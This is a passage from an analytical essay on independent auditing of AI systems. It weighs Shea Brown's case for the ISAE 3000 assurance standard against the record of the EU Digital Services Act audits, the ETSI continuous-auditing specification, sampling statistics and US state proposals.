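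None of this shows that BABL AI has audited its own advice. It says that its auditors have carried out risk and bias assessments for "other clients", which suggests some separation. But Brown also tells vendors that annual audits turn the relationship with the auditor into "an ongoing compliance partnership". That wording is unfortunate, because auditors are supposed to be willing to fail their clients, and there is evidence that inspectors become lenient with familiar ones.

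### The professional bodies

Brown has helped build several of the institutions that might one day discipline AI auditors. He was an original Fellow of ForHumanity, and in 2021 he, Carrier and seven others wrote its paper on New York's bias audits. Werner reported that the other Fellows elected him to ForHumanity's board in November 2024. The biography under his May 2026 post mentions only the fellowship, so he may no longer be a director.

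These ties make the claim of outside oversight less convincing. Lam and colleagues cite the 2021 paper as an example of work by independent standard-setting bodies, but Brown co-wrote it and his firm sells audits under the same law. BABL AI's case study says ForHumanity certified the firm's auditors, while Brown wrote in an April 2026 post that they qualify through the firm's own programme. Practitioners often write the first standards in a small field because few other people know enough to write them. Even so, a certificate from an unrelated body would give outsiders more reason for confidence.

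Brown also co-founded the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA), as his firm announced in *BABL AI's CEO, Dr. Shea Brown, helps Establish International Association of Algorithmic* (Werner, 2023). The association aims to develop standards and certifications for auditors, and Brown wrote in 2026 that it was working on a code of conduct and a way to recognise training. Not all of its founders share his emphasis on criteria. Cathy O'Neil, another co-founder, heads ORCAA, the consultancy that HireVue hired. In *Let's Do the Science! Talking Algorithms with Cathy O'Neill* (Frazier and O'Neil, 2026), she explains why auditing cannot be reduced to a checklist and where it risks creating a false sense of security.

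Brown's connection to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that also writes technical standards, consists mainly of citations in his work. He and his co-authors mention the assessor training in its CertifAIEd programme as an early attempt to standardise auditors' qualifications, and he expects standards from the IEEE and other bodies to eventually cover technical claims about AI systems.

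Such bodies can train auditors and withdraw their certificates, but they cannot stop a vendor from hiring an auditor who was never certified. That auditor's report would satisfy New York's law as well as one from BABL AI would.

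## Whether the financial model fits AI systems

Brown argued in May 2026 that ISAE 3000 already provides the professional structure for AI audits: who counts as independent, what evidence an auditor needs and how to word the conclusion. But he sees three gaps in applying it to AI. The field has few accepted criteria for how an AI system should behave. Auditors have little guidance on applying ideas such as sufficient evidence and material misstatement to systems whose outputs vary. And the firms best able to evaluate a model often lack deep training in assurance, and trained assurance firms often cannot evaluate a model. He wants the field to work on these gaps without changing the structure.

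In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues argue that just writing more audit standards could do harm by producing inconsistent rules that nobody follows. They propose a standing board that would write the standards and revise them as AI changes, and they want audits to cover a model's whole development as well as the finished product. Farley and Lansang propose government-mandated audits under public oversight.

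These proposals are closer to Brown's than they first appear. Manheim and colleagues also take financial accounting as one of their models, and a standing board wrote ISAE 3000. A standards board for AI, like the oversight board that Raji and colleagues propose, could adopt ISAE 3000 and spend its time on criteria, the work Brown ranks first.

### The Digital Services Act

Brown's main evidence is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits cover, among other things, the algorithms that recommend and moderate content. Brown calls them proof that ISAE 3000 can work for algorithms at scale, and says BABL AI helped push the European Commission in that direction.

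Brown overstates how openly the Commission adopted the standard. He writes that it "explicitly benchmarked to ISAE 3000" and referred to ISQM 1, a related standard on how audit firms manage quality, but neither appears in the articles or recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits. In the reporting template, auditors list whatever standards they applied. The regulation does require reasonable assurance, which it defines much as financial auditors do, and it uses the same three-part analysis of audit risk. Some large audit firms had told the Commission that they preferred to apply existing standards, according to the memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), the version it sent to the Council. At least one firm, BDO (2025), reports that it audited the social network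 X under ISAE 3000.

Unlike a financial auditor, who applies accounting rules that the company did not write, an auditor under the DSA bases the criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor has doubts about, the European Commission prescribes the conclusion "positive with comments".

The benchmarks that audited companies write for themselves can be generous. The DSA has rules against users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content, and Facebook set the threshold for "frequently" at seven violations in a year, with a penalty of a 24-hour block. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found this surprisingly lenient. An auditor applying ISAE 3000's test of neutrality ought to question any criterion written by the company being audited.

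#### What the audits found

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the most recent full count. It covers the second round of reports, which the platforms published in 2025. KPMG is itself one of the auditors.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% (19 of 23) |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
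| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions look very bad despite good individual conclusions because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. A platform with 50 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. An overall "negative" is therefore almost no guide to how serious the failures were.

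Auditors also handled similar situations differently. X's auditor reached no negative conclusion on any obligation but still gave a negative overall opinion because the Commission had so many investigations open. For the same reason, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms' audits on one rule about labelling commercial posts and found that every platform passed, even though the auditors seemed to understand the rule differently. Readers therefore cannot safely compare the results, although Brown is right that the DSA produced reports in a common form.

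The sharpest criticism concerns the obligation to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether the platform had a documented process. In at least three audits, the auditors recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but they did not identify any particular feature that should have had one.

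In its audit of YouTube, the accounting firm EY inspected how the company scored its risks, but Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned the scores. EY also stated that it gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other audits. These statements make one of the second round's best results, KPMG's count of no negative conclusions on recommender systems, less impressive. The obligations in that category require a platform to explain the main factors behind its recommendations and offer a version without profiling. A platform can do both while its algorithm recommends videos about self-harm to unhappy teenagers.

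#### Whether missing criteria explain the weakness

Brown largely agrees with the critics about the experience. Most of the requirements concerned procedures, which the big accounting firms could handle, but there were few criteria for how the algorithms behaved, so each firm had to write its own from the text of the law. He concludes that the framework worked and that the failure came from the gaps in the criteria.

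The auditors had warned the European Commission in 2023 that it would be difficult to set criteria independently without benchmarks from the platforms or third parties, and that the results might not be comparable. The Commission recorded that some respondents suggested standards bodies could write the criteria.

Missing criteria do not explain everything, however. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, worked under the same law and reached much firmer conclusions. It ran readability tests to judge whether X's terms were clear, and disclosed its benchmark. It also found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system and advertising affected systemic risks. Holznagel acknowledges that X may simply have complied less than other platforms. But FTI's work shows that an auditor could judge compliance with open-ended obligations without waiting for a standard.

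EY had agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, not to give opinions on legal interpretation. EY's stated criteria for Facebook mostly repeated the law and added Meta's own definitions where it had them. Holznagel thinks auditors should interpret the law themselves and accept that they will sometimes disagree, as lower courts do. This conflicts with Brown's approach, which depends on criteria clear enough for different auditors to apply consistently. Holznagel's approach would probably expose more problems in the first few years. Brown's would be fairer to companies once good criteria existed, but until then auditors could use the lack of criteria as an excuse to be timid.

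Many auditors also declined to reach conclusions where the Commission was already investigating. The European Contact Group, an industry coalition including EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised this in many cases, reasoning that the Commission might have evidence the auditor had not seen. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received no conclusion on some or all of their main systemic-risk obligations. Albert suspects that the audit firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

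FTI did not follow this advice. X rejected FTI's recommendations on systemic risk and then replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld conclusions on the obligations under investigation. X may have had other reasons for the change, and some EU audit regimes require companies to rotate auditors. Still, the change looks very much like opinion shopping, which is a risk when companies choose their own auditors, and better criteria would not have prevented it.

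In November 2026, the Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its feed can draw users into long runs of similar, harmful videos, according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). KPMG's first-round audit of TikTok had given no conclusion on the company's duty to assess such risks.

Some of the third round's reports had still not appeared on December 1, 2026. In one that had, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). FTI rejected Pornhub's argument that site-wide age checks would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Most companies now also compare their child-protection measures with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. These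 guidelines are the kind of external standard Brown wants, and they have at least changed what companies write about, though it is harder to say whether they have made auditors stricter.

### Certifying the organisation

Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. It covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities, documentation and handling of risk, much as ISO 27001 does for information security. Brown considers this certification valuable but thinks it does not test how a particular system behaves. A company can have excellent procedures and still release a hiring model that produces biased results, and an auditor who examines only the procedures will not detect the bias. He recommends both certification for the organisation and assurance for claims about a particular system.

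The distinction is sound, but using ISAE 3000 does not guarantee that an auditor will examine the system. Brown notes that an ISAE 3000 engagement can instead examine a process, for example by checking whether a company carried out a risk assessment. The DSA audits show how easily an audit can end up examining process even when the law also covers algorithms. A buyer should therefore check what the auditor tested before considering which standard the report cites.

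Brown thinks that even when standards for the behaviour of AI systems exist, ISAE 3000 will still be useful for new or unusual claims, because it sets principles and lets the auditor adapt the work. But two auditors who adapt their work differently may produce similar-looking reports that mean different things.

### Systems whose outputs vary

A language model may give different answers to the same question, while the figure on an invoice stays the same. Brown asks how many answers an auditor needs to see before the evidence is sufficient.

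Statistics can answer part of this question. Suppose an auditor tests a hiring tool by changing only the applicant's name, and counts a failure whenever the tool changes its recommendation. The auditor draws 299 applications at random and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

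To support the stronger claim that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need 2,995 trials without a failure. To support the original claim of less than 1% after one failure, the auditor would need 473 trials in total.

The result applies only to conditions like those tested. An auditor who ran one application 299 times would learn almost nothing about other applicants. If only 30 of the 299 applications came from nurses, the failure rate for nurses could still be as high as about 9.5%. Randomly sampling ordinary applications would also teach the auditor little about how the tool handles CVs with hidden instructions meant to manipulate it. The auditor still has to decide whether a failure rate just under 1% is good enough, since it would allow nearly 500 failures for an employer with 50,000 applicants.

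Within Brown's second gap, deciding which cases to sample and how many failures are material is therefore harder than dealing with randomness. The European Commission's DSA rules offer some help. They require samples that represent the whole audit period and reflect personalisation, vulnerable groups such as children, and changes to the service. Auditors must also justify the sample size and specify a materiality threshold, but the rules don't say what that threshold should be.

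### When the system changes after the audit

Even a perfectly chosen sample shows only how the system behaved during the test. In April 2026 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, wrote to the industry about its use of AI. It criticised firms for relying on point-in-time audits and samples, because models "learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few firms had continuous monitoring that could promptly detect bias or declining performance. Brown quotes the letter in his second post of May 2026 and agrees with the criticism. He writes that an audit in March may provide no useful information about the system in use in September.

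Auditing more often or over longer periods helps a little. Under the DSA, each audit must cover the whole period since the previous one. The European Commission noted that some platforms had asked for a point-in-time audit instead. Even with full coverage, an annual report can reach the public long after a platform has changed its algorithm.

The more ambitious answer is to automate the checking. In January 2026 the European standards body ETSI published TS 104 008, a specification for continuous auditing of AI systems. An organisation collects the requirements its system must meet and translates them into measurements and thresholds that a computer can apply. Software then repeatedly gathers evidence, compares it with the thresholds and updates the system's compliance status. In one version an accredited body uses this evidence to maintain a "living certificate", which it can renew or revoke.

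Brown replies that someone must first evaluate the monitor. Suppose a company's software calculates the hiring tool's impact ratio every week and raises an alarm if the ratio falls below 0.8. If the race of most applicants is unknown and the software ignores those applicants, it could report good results for years while the tool rejected nearly everyone in one group. Adding a second AI system to check the first doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to check the second. Brown calls this the bootstrapping problem, and he thinks the chain of checks has to end with an independent professional who examines the evidence on a particular day.

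ETSI's specification supports much of this. Stakeholders must review and approve the choice of measurements before continuous monitoring starts and again after significant changes. A third-party auditor must "verify or formally accept" the company's scope and measurements. Point-in-time reviews therefore remain, but they mainly cover the monitoring system, which should change less often than the AI.

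This is a good argument for independent review of the monitor, but it does not establish that the review must be an ISAE 3000 engagement. ETSI also provides for accredited certification bodies, and a government inspector or technical laboratory could examine the thresholds. ETSI even allows self-assessment, with the provider as its own auditor, so the specification does not require outside review.

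Brown's chain also extends beyond the professional, because auditors need inspectors of their own. Somebody has to decide when a change is significant enough to require a new review. If the company decides, it can keep an old approval in force by calling every change minor.

### State proposals and who could do the work

American states have begun to consider who should verify AI systems. In April 2026 Virginia enacted Chapter 426, which directs the legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the feasibility of a framework for "independent verification organizations" that would assess AI models or applications. The law does not yet settle who may become one or what criteria they would use. The commission has to consider whether there are measurable indicators of risk, what standards exist for reducing risk, how people test whether risk-reduction measures work, and what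 other states do. Its report was due by November 1, 2026.

Brown thinks that ISAE 3000 already resolves most of Virginia's questions. It does provide guidance on competence, evidence and reporting. But whether anyone can measure the relevant risks is a question about criteria, and Brown agrees that the standard provides little guidance on those.

As drafted in 2025, California's AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let the public report misconduct. That would make auditors easier to identify and discipline, but enrolment wouldn't prove their skill. The 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Each organisation would propose its own method of judging risk, which could produce useful experiments but could also let developers look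 for the easiest certifier. Illinois's 2026 measure includes an audit requirement for AI developers, which creates demand for auditors whether or not enough good ones exist.

The accounting profession has been fairly open about its limits. During the DSA consultation, some auditors warned the European Commission that a first audit with reasonable assurance would be difficult to complete. The large firms later refused to give assurance on algorithms' design and operation, which suggests that the difficulty remained. Brown reports that APRA found a similar problem inside financial companies, where many internal audit teams lacked the skills and tools to examine AI.

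ChatGPT's first audit under the Digital Services Act (DSA) will be a harder test of the financial model. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026), so OpenAI must now hire a DSA auditor for it. Under the regulation's timetable, the first audit report is due by about December 2027.
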